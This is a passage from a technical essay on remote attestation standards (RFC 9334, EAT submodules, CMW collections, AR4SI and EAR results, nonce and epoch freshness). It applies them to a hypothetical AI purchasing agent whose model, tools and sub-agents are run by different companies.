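Stacking saves work but can hide information. Suppose a Component Verifier accepts any GPU firmware from version 3 upward, while the Lead Verifier's owner would accept only version 5. If the result contains only "passed", the Lead Verifier cannot tell whether the firmware meets its owner's policy. It would need the firmware version in the result, or a copy of the policy that the Component Verifier applied. The same problem would arise if an agent forwarded a verdict on its model provider, although Richardson and colleagues discuss only devices.

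Freshness also becomes harder to establish. With one Verifier, a single nonce shows that a report is new. With several, each may want to send its own. The draft offers two solutions:

- One external Verifier issues a nonce, and the others use the same value to challenge the components they judge. The first Verifier should sign the nonce so that nobody can change it on the way.
- Each Verifier uses its own nonce, and the Lead Attester shows that the results it received are recent with a technique that RFC 9334 gives for nonces in the passport model.

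According to the slides, nonces have to travel in the opposite direction from Evidence and would need a second set of diagrams. Draft 04 had started on this but hadn't worked it out for each class.

### EAT submodules

A bundle of reports needs a format that both sender and receiver understand. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a format, usually signed, for claims in Evidence or in Attestation Results. The IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published as RFC 9711 in 2025, defines a claim called "submods" for devices with several subsystems. A phone, for example, may have separate subsystems for cellular and Wi-Fi communication, low-power audio and a TEE. The claim is a list of named submodules, each in one of three forms:

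- **A set of claims.** This is for a submodule that has no Attesting Environment of its own, and so no keys of its own. The signature on the surrounding token protects its claims.
- **A digest.** The token contains only a hash of the submodule's claims, and the claims themselves travel separately. If anyone changes them on the way, the hash no longer matches.
- **A nested token.** This is for a submodule that has its own keys. The device places the submodule's complete signed token inside the outer one and signs the whole.

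The first form suits class 0, and draft 04 proposes something very close to it for that class. A nested token suits components that sign for themselves. A token sent alongside the main one has no cryptographic tie to it, so an attacker could replace a faulty subsystem's report with a good one from another device. With nesting, the outer signature prevents that swap after the device has signed, but it doesn't help if the device had already accepted the wrong report.

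A submodule can contain further submodules, which suits a multi-chassis router. A submodule inherits nothing from the token that encloses it, so it has to contain all of its own claims, including its identity. The format sets no rules on what a submodule represents. One manufacturer might give a GPU its own submodule and another might include it in the main claims, so the device's documentation has to describe the choice for the Verifier.

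EAT also has a claim for reporting the outcome of a comparison with Reference Values. Its possible values are success, failure, not run, and measurement absent. A Verifier can include this claim in its results. A device can also use it when one of its subsystems checks another, such as when a TEE measures a phone's main operating system. Such a device would do part of the work of class 2's inside Verifier without producing a full Attestation Result.

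### The CMW collection

EAT works best when the components can produce EAT tokens, but many existing chips have their own formats. The Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW), which became RFC 9999 in July 2026, labels any attestation message so that software can carry it without interpreting it. Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)*, define a basic record with the message, its format and an optional marker that identifies it as Evidence, Endorsements, Reference Values, an appraisal policy or an Attestation Result. A program reads the format and passes the message to a component that can process it.

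A collection can hold several wrapped messages, each with its own label. The standard's example is a data center server in which one Attesting Environment reports on the main processor, another on a network card and a third on the GPU. One sample collection contains Evidence from two Attesters and an Attestation Result for another, the kind of mixture classes 2, 3P and 5 need. Collections can contain other collections, and one collection can carry messages about several devices.

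An optional identifier for the whole collection specifies how to interpret the labels and can describe which messages the collection may contain. A server maker could use it to define a format with one processor report and up to eight GPU reports. The identifier does not show how many GPUs a particular server has, so a Verifier that needs this number depends on the lead's Evidence about the layout.

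A CMW is a wrapper and has no security of its own. A signed report inside it keeps its signature, but an unsigned collection doesn't prevent anyone from adding, removing or exchanging reports. The standard defines ways to sign a CMW. For a single device, it requires cryptographic binding between the pieces of Evidence but lets the Attester's designer choose how. An EAT with nested tokens usually has an outer signature over all of them, although the format also allows an outer token without one.

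A CMW collection can hold EAT tokens next to reports in a chip maker's own format, and a signed web token can include a CMW as one of its claims. CMW collections aren't fully compatible with DICE, because the Trusted Computing Group's version of the wrapper can't encode them.

### A confidential virtual machine with a GPU

Provider B's server, with its Intel processor and NVIDIA GPU, resembles a composite that cloud companies already offer. Intel and NVIDIA each have their own keys and their own service for verifying reports.

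Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its attestation service, describes one way to check both. It has the following steps:

1. Client software collects Evidence about the confidential virtual machine from the processor side, and separate Evidence from the GPU driver.
2. The client combines the two and sends them to Intel Trust Authority.
3. Intel's service verifies the processor's Evidence itself and sends the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
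4. NVIDIA's service judges the GPU's report. As a post on Intel's community site explains, it fetches the expected measurements, checks the signatures on the report and on those measurements, makes the comparison and returns its result as a signed EAT.

This is class 3B in the taxonomy. Intel's service is the Lead Verifier, NVIDIA's service is the Component Verifier, and the stacking happens between them. This classification is inferred from the published steps, but it matches the slides, which give GPUs as an example of that class. How to choose a Component Verifier is an open question in general, but it is easy here because NVIDIA runs a service for its own GPUs. According to the post, users can also call NVIDIA's service directly. If the virtual machine did so and passed on the signed result with its own Evidence, the arrangement would be closer to class 3P.

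The two reports come from separate hardware and are linked through the virtual machine. Intel describes the processor's TEE as an orchestrator that exchanges keys with the GPU and sets up an encrypted channel for the data that passes between them, so the virtual machine's software can know which GPU it is using. A remote Verifier receives a valid Intel quote, which identifies the software that started in the virtual machine, and a valid GPU report. To conclude that this GPU serves this machine, the Verifier must also know that the measured software accepts a report only from the GPU with which it has set up the channel. Otherwise, the two valid signatures show only that a good virtual machine and a good GPU both exist.

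Census Labs, a security company, tested the combination on Google Cloud, using early-access machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It examined how the machines generate quotes, whether measurements are reproducible, how the keys depend on one another and how verification works at run time. It found that the core attestation steps worked as expected. This supports the vendors' descriptions, though the test covered only one cloud and one generation of GPU.

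The Relying Party still has to interpret two verdicts. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common result format for Intel confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It defines claims about the combined environment, so a customer's software wouldn't have to interpret each manufacturer's report. The draft, dated 19 July 2026, is an individual proposal by authors from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

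Supplier E could accept such a result for Provider B's server without knowing much about either chip. The result would describe a machine that one company operates, with a GPU attached to the virtual machine that reports on it. The router's main slot can similarly list the other slots that are physically connected to it. Firm A's agent, however, reaches Provider B and Firm D over the internet, so any layout it reported would be a record, written by A's own software, of the services it had called.

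## The passport and background-check models

In classes 3B and 3P, the parts of one device reach an outside Verifier by different routes. The same choice applies to a single Attester. Firm A can have its Evidence judged in advance and bring Supplier E the result, which Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model. Or it can give E the Evidence and let E have it judged, which they call the background-check model.

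### Bringing the verdict

A citizen sends an application and a birth certificate to a passport office, receives a passport and shows it at any border. The purchase would follow the same flow.

1. Firm A's virtual machine sends its Evidence to a Verifier.
2. The Verifier compares the Evidence with its policy and returns a signed Attestation Result.
3. A stores the result. It is opaque to A, meaning that A's software carries it without interpreting it.
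4. A sends the result to E with an order, and may add claims of its own.
5. E checks the Verifier's signature and applies its own policy. A can show the same result to other suppliers.

Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the passport model can fail. The Verifier may reject the Evidence, E may reject a genuine result because its own policy is stricter, or the Verifier may be unreachable. An outage affects A only when A needs a new result, because E never contacts the Verifier.

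An attacker could also copy a result and present it as their own. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the Attesting Environment to add a signature that covers the Verifier's signature. E can check that the key used for the added signature belongs to the machine the Verifier judged. An attacker who has the result but not the key can't produce that signature.

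### Handing over the Evidence

The background-check model resembles an employer contacting a job applicant's former employers directly. A sends its Evidence to E, which forwards it to a Verifier, receives a result, and applies its own policy. The Evidence is opaque to E here only in the sense that E's software doesn't need to understand it. E can still read it unless A has encrypted it for the Verifier.

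The Verifier or E can reject A here too, but a Verifier outage is more disruptive. Every order that needs a new check has to wait until the Verifier is back, and even when it is running, E can't proceed until the Verifier replies.

The two models can also be combined. If E ran the Verifier on its own machine, the two roles would need no protocol between them. One device could use a passport to join a network and a background check to get confidential data from a server. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a Relying Party that obtains a result by background check and gives it back to the Attester, which uses it as a passport elsewhere. In the purchase, A could show the result that E obtained to its next supplier, provided that supplier accepts E's Verifier.

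### Why results need a common format

In the passport model, only A and its Verifier have to agree on a format for Evidence, so AMD's report can stay in AMD's format as long as the Verifier can parse it. The Verifier's result has to fit in the protocol A and E use for orders, and E has to be able to read it. If A buys from twenty suppliers, twenty ordering systems read the result, but only one Verifier reads the Evidence. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that standardization matters more for results than for Evidence.

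The background-check model restricts the Evidence format even less, because the Relying Party only has to wrap the Evidence and forward it to the Verifier. The Relying Party still reads the Verifier's result, so a common result format helps in this model too. Birkholz and colleagues advise using a format that the Relying Party already has code for, because each extra parser gives an attacker more code to target.

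### AR4SI and its four tiers

"Attestation Results for Secure Interactions" (AR4SI), a draft by Voit and colleagues, defines a vocabulary for a Verifier's results. The Verifier can report on eight aspects of an Attester: the identity of the particular machine, its configuration, the programs in memory, the files on disk, the hardware and firmware, whether outsiders can see into its memory, how it protects stored secrets, and where its data comes from. For each one, it gives a whole number that falls into one of four tiers.

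| Tier | Standard values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, −1 | no conclusion: too little Evidence, Evidence the Verifier can't evaluate, or a Verifier malfunction |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | the Verifier supports this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | the Verifier has a reservation |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | the Verifier considers the Attester untrustworthy in this respect |

Vendors can use the remaining negative numbers for their own reasons. If several values apply, the Verifier has to choose from the worst tier. A missing aspect should count as a 0. The value 1 applies when a Verifier understands only some parts of a composite attester.

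The tiers let E write a short policy, such as "accept if hardware and programs are both affirming", but they also hide differences. For programs in memory, a value of 2 means that only approved programs have loaded during and after startup, while 3 means this only for startup. Firm A's typical launch digest would support a 3, but a policy based only on the tier would treat it the same as a 2, because both are affirming. *AR4SI and EAR*, a slide deck from the IETF's 122nd meeting, lists splitting this claim into separate startup and run-time claims as a hot topic. The May 2026 draft still has one claim.

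Almost any agent that reads ordinary web pages would get a warning on the claim about sources of data if its Verifier reported that claim. The claim is affirming only if all the essential data came from other Attesters with good recent appraisals, and data from an unattested source gives it a value of 32, which is a warning. Firm C's price tool has no Attesting Environment, so A would get the same warning for using it. A Verifier may leave the claim out, and for confidential virtual machines Voit and colleagues note that the application's own code would have to support it.

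### EAR, the token that carries the tiers

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a token called EAR that holds these numbers. EAR is an EAT, so it can use the submodules described earlier to hold one appraisal for each Attester that the Verifier judged separately. The token must also contain its time of issue and the identity of the Verifier's software. It can include an expiry time and a map of which Attesters sit beneath which others.

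Each appraisal has a summary tier, which can be no better than the worst number in the detailed list. The Verifier may also name the policies it applied. This partly solves the problem of a bare "passed", because E can look up each policy and see, for instance, the oldest GPU firmware it allows.

The summary can still mislead. Fossati and colleagues give the example of an Arm machine with separate appraisals for the platform and for the realm that runs on it. The realm's summary is "affirming", but the Verifier judged only the realm's identity and made no claim about its programs. They explain that the platform's Verifier may not know the right Reference Values for a customer's workload, and they leave the Relying Party to finish the appraisal. If E read only the summary, it would accept code that nobody had checked. Fossati and colleagues also recommend against dropping the detailed list,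 because doing so reduces the quality of the result.

AR4SI and EAR are both drafts that the IETF's working group on remote attestation has adopted and intends for the standards track, which puts them ahead of the individual proposals on agents. AR4SI is at draft 10, which expires on 19 November 2026. Voit and colleagues posted the previous version in August 2025. It had lapsed by February 2026, and they replaced it three months later. EAR is at draft 04, dated 26 May 2026, which expires on 27 November. The IETF's tracker shows EAR waiting for a document it refers to, probably AR4SI, since EAR takes its tiers from it. The security sections of both drafts are still placeholders. Project Veraison, an open-source effort under the Linux Foundation, has code for EAR in three programming languages and rates its most mature package as alpha.

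### Telling how old a message is

Evidence describes a machine at one moment, so the receiver estimates the age of a message and compares it with a limit it chooses. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the age.

The simplest way to show that attestation evidence is recent is a signed timestamp. Both sides then need clocks that agree and that an attacker can't reset, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area.

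With a nonce, the receiver can check freshness itself, because the signed answer must be newer than the nonce. This takes an extra round trip, and the receiver has to remember every nonce it has sent. The nonce also shows only that the signature is recent, because a machine can sign a hash that it recorded a month ago.

Epoch identifiers are values that a distributor broadcasts at intervals to everyone involved. An Attester includes the latest identifier in its Evidence, and the receiver accepts the Evidence if the identifier matches one of the last few broadcasts. Only the distributor needs a clock, many parties can reuse the same value, and the amount a Verifier must store doesn't grow with the number of Attesters. But an attacker who can alter the broadcasts can stop the epoch from advancing for everyone, and one who delays them can get a Verifier to accept old Evidence from a machine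 that has since been compromised. Numbering the broadcasts exposes missing or reordered ones but doesn't stop the delay attack.

The appendix to RFC 9334 includes the following worked timeline for a passport with nonces, shown here with invented clock readings in seconds. The three clocks don't agree and don't need to.

| Whose clock | Reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1,000 | A's machine records the hash of its software |
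| Verifier | 200 | The Verifier sends A a nonce |
| Firm A | 4,600 | A signs Evidence with the nonce and the age of the hash, 3,600 |
| Verifier | 203 | The Verifier issues a result with a lifetime of 3,600 |
| Supplier E | 9,000 | E sends A a different nonce |
| Firm A | 6,400 | A sends the result, E's nonce and the time since it made the Evidence, 1,800 |
| Supplier E | 9,005 | E accepts the order |

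The Verifier subtracts 200 from 203, so the Evidence is at most 3 seconds old. It then adds the 3,600 seconds that A reported and gets an age of about an hour for the hash. E adds its own 5 seconds to A's 1,800 and gets 1,805 seconds, about half an hour. E accepts the order if its limit is an hour and refuses it if the limit is fifteen minutes.

A supplies the figure of 1,800 seconds. Birkholz and colleagues allow the calculation only if E decides, from a result it trusts, that A reports time differences correctly. If A's TEE has to ask the host for the time, the cloud company that runs the host could make A report thirty minutes as one.

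Their timeline also checks the result's lifetime, but counts only from E's nonce. The result had already spent 1,800 of its 3,600 seconds in A's storage, and E would have to add those here as well. Without them, the check counts only 5 seconds and would let E go on using the result for almost another hour.

### One purchase, 200 orders an hour

Suppose, for illustration, that A sends E 200 orders an hour, and that for each order E wants a verdict on A, B and D, but not on C, which has nothing to judge. Suppose also that B's Evidence includes a hash of the model it is serving, which a launch Measurement alone wouldn't provide.

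B gets a result at minute 0 that is valid for one hour, then changes its model at minute 10. The result is now wrong but remains valid for another 50 minutes, during which E accepts about 167 orders. A fresh check at the next order would have caught the change.

| How long E accepts a result | Appraisals per hour | Longest a change can go unnoticed | Orders accepted in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
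| one order | 600 | until the next order | at most 1 |
| 5 minutes | 36 | 5 minutes | about 17 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 1 hour | 200 |

Either model can produce either row of the table. E can keep a background-check result for an hour, and A can fetch a new passport for each order. The number of appraisals differs between the models when A deals with more suppliers. With ten suppliers like E, hourly passports still take 3 appraisals an hour, because all ten see the same passports. Ten suppliers that each run their own hourly background checks need 30 appraisals an hour, and if they check every order they need 6,000. Voit and colleagues list this load on the Verifier first among the drawbacks of background checks, along with the delay and the exposure of Evidence.

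They propose a combination that keeps most of the savings:

1. The Attester sends Evidence to a Verifier at regular intervals and gets back a signed result, as in the passport model.
2. When the Attester wants to deal with a Relying Party, the Relying Party sends a nonce.
3. The Attesting Environment signs the nonce, a hash of the result and, if useful, a small amount of new Evidence.
4. The Relying Party checks the signatures and the age of the result with a small Verifier of its own. It ignores any claims it doesn't accept from the original Verifier.

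In the purchase, B could include the current hash of its model in step 3. E would then see at minute 11 that the hash no longer matched the state the Verifier had judged, without needing a full appraisal. But B's hardware would have to sign something for every order, and E would need to know which hash the result referred to. If B sent no new Evidence, the signature would prove only that B still held its key, and E would again have to wait for the hour to end.

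### What the Evidence gives away

Evidence describes a machine in detail, which makes it useful to an attacker. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of Evidence showing that a device runs a weak version of its firmware, which tells an attacker what to target. The Verifier sees the Evidence in both models, and in the background-check model the Relying Party may see it too.

When Evidence passes between companies, the recipient can also be a competitor. Suppose Provider B sends its Evidence to every customer that asks. A rival could open an account, learn which processor and GPU firmware B uses, and see from the changing hashes how often B updates its software. If the Evidence includes a hash of the model, the rival could also tell when B replaced it. Firm A has a similar problem with its system prompt. A hash doesn't reveal the text, but someone who guesses the exact wording can confirm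 it by hashing the guess and comparing the two.

A and B could encrypt their Evidence so that only the Verifier can read it. Birkholz and colleagues expect this sort of protection when Evidence passes through a party that isn't meant to appraise it. Voit and colleagues object that hiding the Evidence from the Relying Party could devalue the appraisal. E would then be relying on the Verifier's word alone, as it already does in the passport model.

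Passports can also leak Evidence. An EAR token has an optional field for the complete original Evidence, intended for auditors and other Verifiers, and Fossati and colleagues say it should be possible to turn the field off. If A's Verifier fills it in, A shows every supplier the Evidence that the passport was supposed to keep private. The Verifier sees all the Evidence in both models, so Birkholz and colleagues make the Attester responsible for sending it only to Verifiers it trusts, if necessary after the Verifier has attested itself. They also mention Direct Anonymous Attestation, which shows that a machine belongs to a large group of genuine machines without showing which one it is. That would help a phone owner more than it would help B, whose customers already know whose server they are calling.

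Unlike the passport, the background check shows the Verifier that E is dealing with A, and roughly how often, because E asks the Verifier about A. With 200 fresh checks an hour, the Verifier could count the orders.

Privacy work on these formats is at an early stage. AR4SI's privacy section is still empty, and an Internet-Draft on the subject, *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), appeared in May.

### When several Verifiers each want a nonce

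The timeline above has one Verifier. If A, B and D each have a different one, and E sends a nonce too, one report can't simply serve them all. In Richardson and colleagues' scheme, an Attester accepts a single nonce per request, typically 32 or 64 bytes long. Their two candidate solutions, one signed nonce for all the Verifiers or a separate one for each, have different drawbacks in the purchase.

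With a shared nonce, all the Evidence is newer than one known moment. But B's Verifier has to accept a nonce it didn't choose, and the signature shows where the nonce came from, not whether it is new. B's Verifier would need to keep a list of past nonces or trust the first Verifier not to repeat one. The bigger drawback is that saved results can't be reused, because they answer an older nonce. If each order brings a new nonce, appraisals go from 3 an hour back to 600.

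Separate nonces work with hourly passports because each Attester can use the method in the timeline to show how old its result is. E then gets three different ages, say 2 minutes for A, 50 for B and 10 for D, and has to decide how old to consider the whole. Voit and colleagues list a version of this problem among their unsolved issues, asking whose proof of freshness should accompany the combined results of several Verifiers when a lead Verifier signs them. The cautious choice is to use the oldest age, 50 minutes.

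EAR makes the cautious answer harder to apply than it should be. Each appraisal can carry its own nonce, separate from the token's, but only the party that sent a nonce can use it to judge the appraisal's age. The whole token has only one issue time. If a lead Verifier signed a new token at minute 50 containing B's appraisal from minute 0, the token would look new to E. The Verifier could prevent this by setting the token to expire when its oldest appraisal does, but the expiry time is optional and the draft has no such rule.

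Epoch identifiers would avoid the conflict, although Richardson and colleagues don't list them as a candidate. A, B and D could all include the same broadcast value in their Evidence, and every Verifier could recognize it. Inside a router, the main slot is well placed to distribute that value. Across five companies, someone would have to run the service, and the others would have to trust its clock.

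## The view that a multi-operator agent is already a composite attester

RFC 9334 doesn't rule out a layout recorded by software, and it doesn't require the parts of a composite device to be in the same box or have the same owner. The argument that Firm A's agent is a composite attester starts from that wording.

### What the texts allow

Birkholz and colleagues assign roles to entities and explain that they often write "device" only because readers find the word more intuitive. In one of their use cases, the Attester can be an application that tries to control physical equipment, which is similar to an agent trying to place an order.

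A composite device has multiple parts, and a Verifier must appraise all of them. The purchasing agent fits that description. Firm A's orchestrator may be sound, but the order can still be bad if someone has swapped the model behind it or altered the sub-agent that agreed on the price.

Other passages answer objections that a reader might raise:

- The parts sit in different data centers. As with the multi-chassis router, their Evidence may travel over a network.
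- The parts have different structures. Designers may combine the RFC's arrangements into more complex ones, so A's layered virtual machine and B's server with its GPUs can both belong to one composite.
- Several companies are involved. One entity can hold several roles, and several entities can cooperate to fill a single role. A, B and D could therefore act together as one Attester.

The working group on remote attestation (RATS) has since adopted a draft that mentions AI, *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It defines a Composite Attester as a composite device, a layered Attester or any combination of the two, and a Component Attester as whatever produces one piece of Evidence that a Component Verifier can appraise. Neither definition mentions ownership. In one of the draft's use cases, a workload runs inside a confidential virtual machine,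 and the first example of a workload is an AI model. The platform and the workload come from different suppliers, and a separate Verifier appraises each. The draft is a first version, dated 5 May 2026, and expires on 6 November.

This use case supports the view less than it seems to, because the AI model runs inside the machine that reports on it, whereas Firm A's agent calls a model on another company's server. The RFC's multi-chassis router has a similar limit, since its network links connect boxes that an operator manages as one router. RFC 9334 gives no test for when a group of machines counts as one entity, so it permits the extension to agents but does not address it.

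### What people at the IETF have argued

Yogesh Deshpande of Arm, first author on the multi-Verifier draft, has come closest to the general claim. In a talk at an open-source conference in February, *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads* (Deshpande, 2026), he said that an Attester is a collection of Attesters, and that one has to assess the whole composition before making a decision based on trust. His example was a system for training models, with a processor and one or more GPUs.

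In July he reminded the RATS mailing list of a side meeting called "Remote Attestation Challenges for AI Agents", according to the IETF's list archive. The group's formal program that week, the IETF's *RATS Agenda* (2026) for 22 July, has ten minutes for the multi-Verifier draft and its future direction, and no item on agents.

Others have applied the RATS roles to agents without using the composite model. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 (RATS) Architecture Alignment* (2025), a design decision for its agent governance toolkit, matches the roles to a handshake between agents. It found that the toolkit had no way for a third party to endorse an agent. Sokolov (2026), in an individual Internet-Draft of 16 July, treats hardware-backed records of agents' actions as RATS Evidence, which one or more Verifiers can appraise together with the platform's Evidence. An August revision of the draft supports the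 wide reading of RFC 9334 by stating that "RATS roles are functions rather than deployment units", though its Attester is the software that runs one agent.

Henk Birkholz, the first author of RFC 9334, treats agents that work across companies as an auditing question. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Birkholz, 2026), a message to the RATS list, proposes a charter for a new working group. The charter describes agents that interact across several trust domains and start actions without a person overseeing each step. The group would define records of who delegated what to whom and use RATS to establish that they are authentic. The charter doesn't mention composite attesters. Sato (2026) replied with a proposal to combine RATS with a signed audit record for agents.

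A proposal by Steven Mih of the Action State Group could count against a single composite. His lightning talk abstract, which the IETF (2026) published for its July meeting, describes agents that act across organizations with no shared trust domain. He would keep the checks on authorization, identity, the action and the audit log as separate Verifier outputs, joined only by a hash of the action, to avoid "collapsing them into one trust root". His demonstration deliberately shows one check failing while another passes.

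A composite attester doesn't require that collapse, since a Verifier can report on each component separately. Mih's warning applies if E reads only a summary verdict on the whole agent. Neither he nor the others argue for or against treating an agent with parts at several companies as one composite device, so the mapping that follows is an inference from the device model.

### The purchase as a collection of Evidence

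Supplier E is the Relying Party and stays outside the composite. Firm A is the Lead Attester because its orchestrator is the only part that deals with E and the only one that can identify which services it called. Provider B is a nested composite led by its Intel virtual machine, with its GPUs as components. Firm D's enclave is a Component Attester. Firm C has no Attesting Environment, so it can't be any kind of Attester.

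A also has to describe the layout, and the SEV-SNP report has no field for a list of components. A's agent code could write the list as a separate document and include the document's hash in the data behind the report's 64 free bytes, along with the nonce and the connection key. If A used a CMW collection, the bundle would look like this:

| Item | Who produces it | Whose root key stands behind it | What a Verifier learns |
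|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SEV-SNP report | the chip under A's virtual machine | AMD | which image A's machine started from, and the hash that covers item 2 |
| 2. Layout list | A's agent code | none of its own; item 1 covers it | which services A's code reports using |
| 3a. Intel quote | B's server | Intel | which software started in B's virtual machine |
| 3b. GPU reports | each of B's GPUs | NVIDIA | each GPU's firmware and settings |
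| 3c. B's layout list | software in B's virtual machine | none of its own; item 3a can cover it | which GPUs B's software reports using |
| 4. Intel quote | D's enclave | Intel | which sub-agent code D started |

Item 2 would have three entries: B as the model, with its Evidence in item 3; D as the negotiator, with its Evidence in item 4; and C as the price tool, with no Evidence. Each entry would include an address and the public key that A's code expects to find there. B might prefer to send a verdict instead of items 3a to 3c, and the parts might need different Verifiers, so this is a class 5 mixture in the taxonomy.

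With the list, a Verifier can detect that a part is missing. Richardson and colleagues would reject a car with three wheels, and E's Verifier could likewise reject a bundle in which item 2 mentions a negotiator but item 4 is missing.

All the root keys belong to chip makers, so item 4 shows that a genuine Intel machine started a particular program, but not that Firm D runs that machine. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about laptops. A company may want to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, and for that it needs information about the individual machine. A router's owner has an inventory of the cards it bought, but E has no inventory of D's servers, so someone would have to tell it which keys are D's. It is a separate problem to establish whether the six items describe parts that worked on the same order.

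### The component that cannot attest

Only class 0 of the taxonomy allows a component without an Attesting Environment, and it requires a Lead Attester that can read the component's memory. A receives only the replies that C's server sends over the internet, and C's operator can change everything that produces them.

So C can appear only as a line in A's list, such as "price tool at this address, with this key". This is accurate, because A's software can identify the address it called and the key used in the response, but it describes only A's configuration. Birkholz and colleagues require that Evidence be securely associated with its Target Environment, and nothing on C's server can provide that link.

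C's position also shows a problem with the definition of a composite device. If C is part of the agent, nobody can complete the appraisal, whereas if it is not, the composite consists of A, B and D, and its verdict does not cover C, which supplied the prices.

The exclusion is easier to defend if A's code treats C's prices as untrusted input. Suppose the code rejects any quote more than 10% above the last price paid, and A's Measurement covers that rule. A false price from C can then do only limited damage, and E can learn the limit from A's Evidence. No comparable check covers everything a language model might write, so an unattested model provider would leave a much larger gap in the attestation than an unattested price tool.

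### A Lead Attester with something to gain

One owner chooses all of a router's parts or buys them together from a vendor. The owner usually wants to know about a bad card, so the main slot's list serves both the owner and the Verifier. In the purchase, however, A writes the software that makes the list, and A wants E to accept the order.

Suppose D's enclave runs an old version that E's Verifier would reject. A removes D from item 2 and leaves out item 4. The nonce is fresh, every signature is valid, and the list matches the bundle, so E accepts an order whose price came from a sub-agent that E would have rejected.

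A defender can answer that remote attestation is meant to work even when a machine's owner is dishonest. According to an IETF draft on its security, RATS assumes an adversary at the endpoint, who may have root access or physical control of the machine. This is a good answer for item 1, since A can't make AMD's chip report a false launch digest by ordinary means. But A's own code writes item 2, and the chip signs whatever hash that code supplies.

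The defender then has to rely on the code. Suppose A's image contains a fixed list of permitted endpoints, refuses to call any others, and copies that same list into item 2. If A deletes D from the list, the code can no longer reach D, and the shorter list is true. If A changes the code so that it calls D and hides the call, the launch digest changes. This removes the conflict of interest from anything that happens inside the virtual machine, provided that E's Verifier has suitable Reference Values:

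- It needs the launch digest of an image whose source someone other than A has read and rebuilt, so that the Verifier knows the code enforces the list. Few deployments today allow this, as Wilde and colleagues found.
- It needs a list of approved endpoints with a key for each. An address alone isn't enough, because whoever controls it can move it to another machine.
- It needs values for B's and D's software, to judge items 3 and 4. A has no authority over these and may not know them.

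The number of values the Verifier needs depends on where A keeps the endpoint list. If the agent has ten optional tools and A builds each selection into the image, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible digests. If the image stays the same and the list travels separately as item 2, the Verifier needs one digest and ten approved entries, or 11 values. Birkholz and colleagues allow this, since a Verifier may check a claim against an approved set instead of a single value. A separate list doesn't help when the agent may open any web page, because nobody can approve a list of the whole web.

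The measured code can't account for work that A does elsewhere. A could negotiate with D from an ordinary server and pass the agreed price into the virtual machine as part of its instructions. The code would then place the order and truthfully report that it never called D. A router's chassis marks where the device ends, and a card outside it carries no traffic for the router. A, however, decides which of its computers belong to "the agent", and measuring one machine can't show that the others had no part in the order. E could reduce this problem by accepting only orders whose price the measured code obtained itself, but E would then have to know the code well enough to tell.

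The list also covers only the calls A's machine makes. If D's sub-agent uses other services, D would have to lead a nested composite and supply its own list. D has an interest in the order too, so E would need the same assurances about D's code as about A's.

### Parts that decline to attest

A line card reports to the main slot because someone designed it to. RFC 9334 defines the messages that parties may exchange but leaves it to protocols and policies to require them, so it doesn't oblige Provider B or Firm D to report to A.

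B even has grounds for refusing, since an Attester should send its Evidence only to Verifiers it trusts, and B may have no reason to trust one that A or E picked. Deshpande and colleagues give similar reluctance as one reason for using several Verifiers, because a company may not want to share its Reference Values, or its policy for judging a component, with a single central Verifier. Their designs let B choose its own Verifier, which helps a provider that is willing to attest but wants to limit what it reveals, though they can't make an unwilling provider take part.

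Firm A could contractually require B and D to supply Evidence, as a router maker can with its suppliers. E has no contract with either, so it can press them only by refusing the order. E loses a sale each time it refuses, and a large model provider is unlikely to change its practice for one supplier of one customer.

### Tools that change after the appraisal

Birkholz and colleagues concede that an Attester's state may change immediately after it produces Evidence. The device texts also allow for changes in the set of parts. Deshpande and colleagues, for example, mention data center racks that receive thousands of new chips. A person has to install this hardware, and the main slot can detect a new card when it appears.

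An agent can add a tool while it is working. According to an individual IETF draft on dynamic attestation, agents may update their models, tools and policies at times unrelated to maintenance or the start of an encrypted connection. If an agent changes while a connection is open, a party that checked it at the start may authorize a sensitive action based on outdated information.

The problem has come up in SEAT, the IETF working group on combining attestation with encrypted connections. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting, a use case about agents whose trusted software changes rapidly was offered on Yuning Jiang's behalf, if the group considered it in scope. By July 2026 the group had its own use-case document, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026). An earlier version, an individual IETF draft, defines an AI agent partly as having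 a choice of model, tools and a prompt template that can change independently of the program, and usually more often than the platform beneath it.

In the purchase, E's Verifier might approve the agent at 9:00 with B, C and D on its list. At 9:04 the agent adds a price service from a sixth company, and at 9:05 it sends an order. The 9:00 result is still within its lifetime, but the list is out of date. SEV-SNP has no registers that A could update after launch, so A's code would need a new report with a new hash for each change, and E would have to learn about each new report.

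A's code could instead attach to each order a list of only the services it called for that order. With 200 orders an hour, AMD's chip would sign 200 reports an hour, and a tool that A added at 9:04 would appear with the first order that used it. The list would record what the agent did for one customer, and no main slot has to provide such a record. RFC 9334 allows this because it counts telemetry as possible Evidence and leaves the content of claims open. It defines no claim for a tool call, so A and E would have to agree on what an entry means.

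## The view that agents need new claims about models, tools and actions

RFC 9334 leaves the content of claims open, so anyone can define a claim for a tool call without changing the architecture. Five Internet-Drafts from June 2025 to August 2026 take roughly this approach for agents. They keep the roles of Attester, Verifier and Relying Party and add terms for what Supplier E would want to know about Firm A's agent, such as which model it consults, which tools it may call and what it has done. Three of the five build directly on EAT, which has no claims specific to AI.

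A new claim can give E a fact that a Verifier can check, or give A a standard place to describe itself. The drafts contain both kinds, often in the same token.

### Describing the agent

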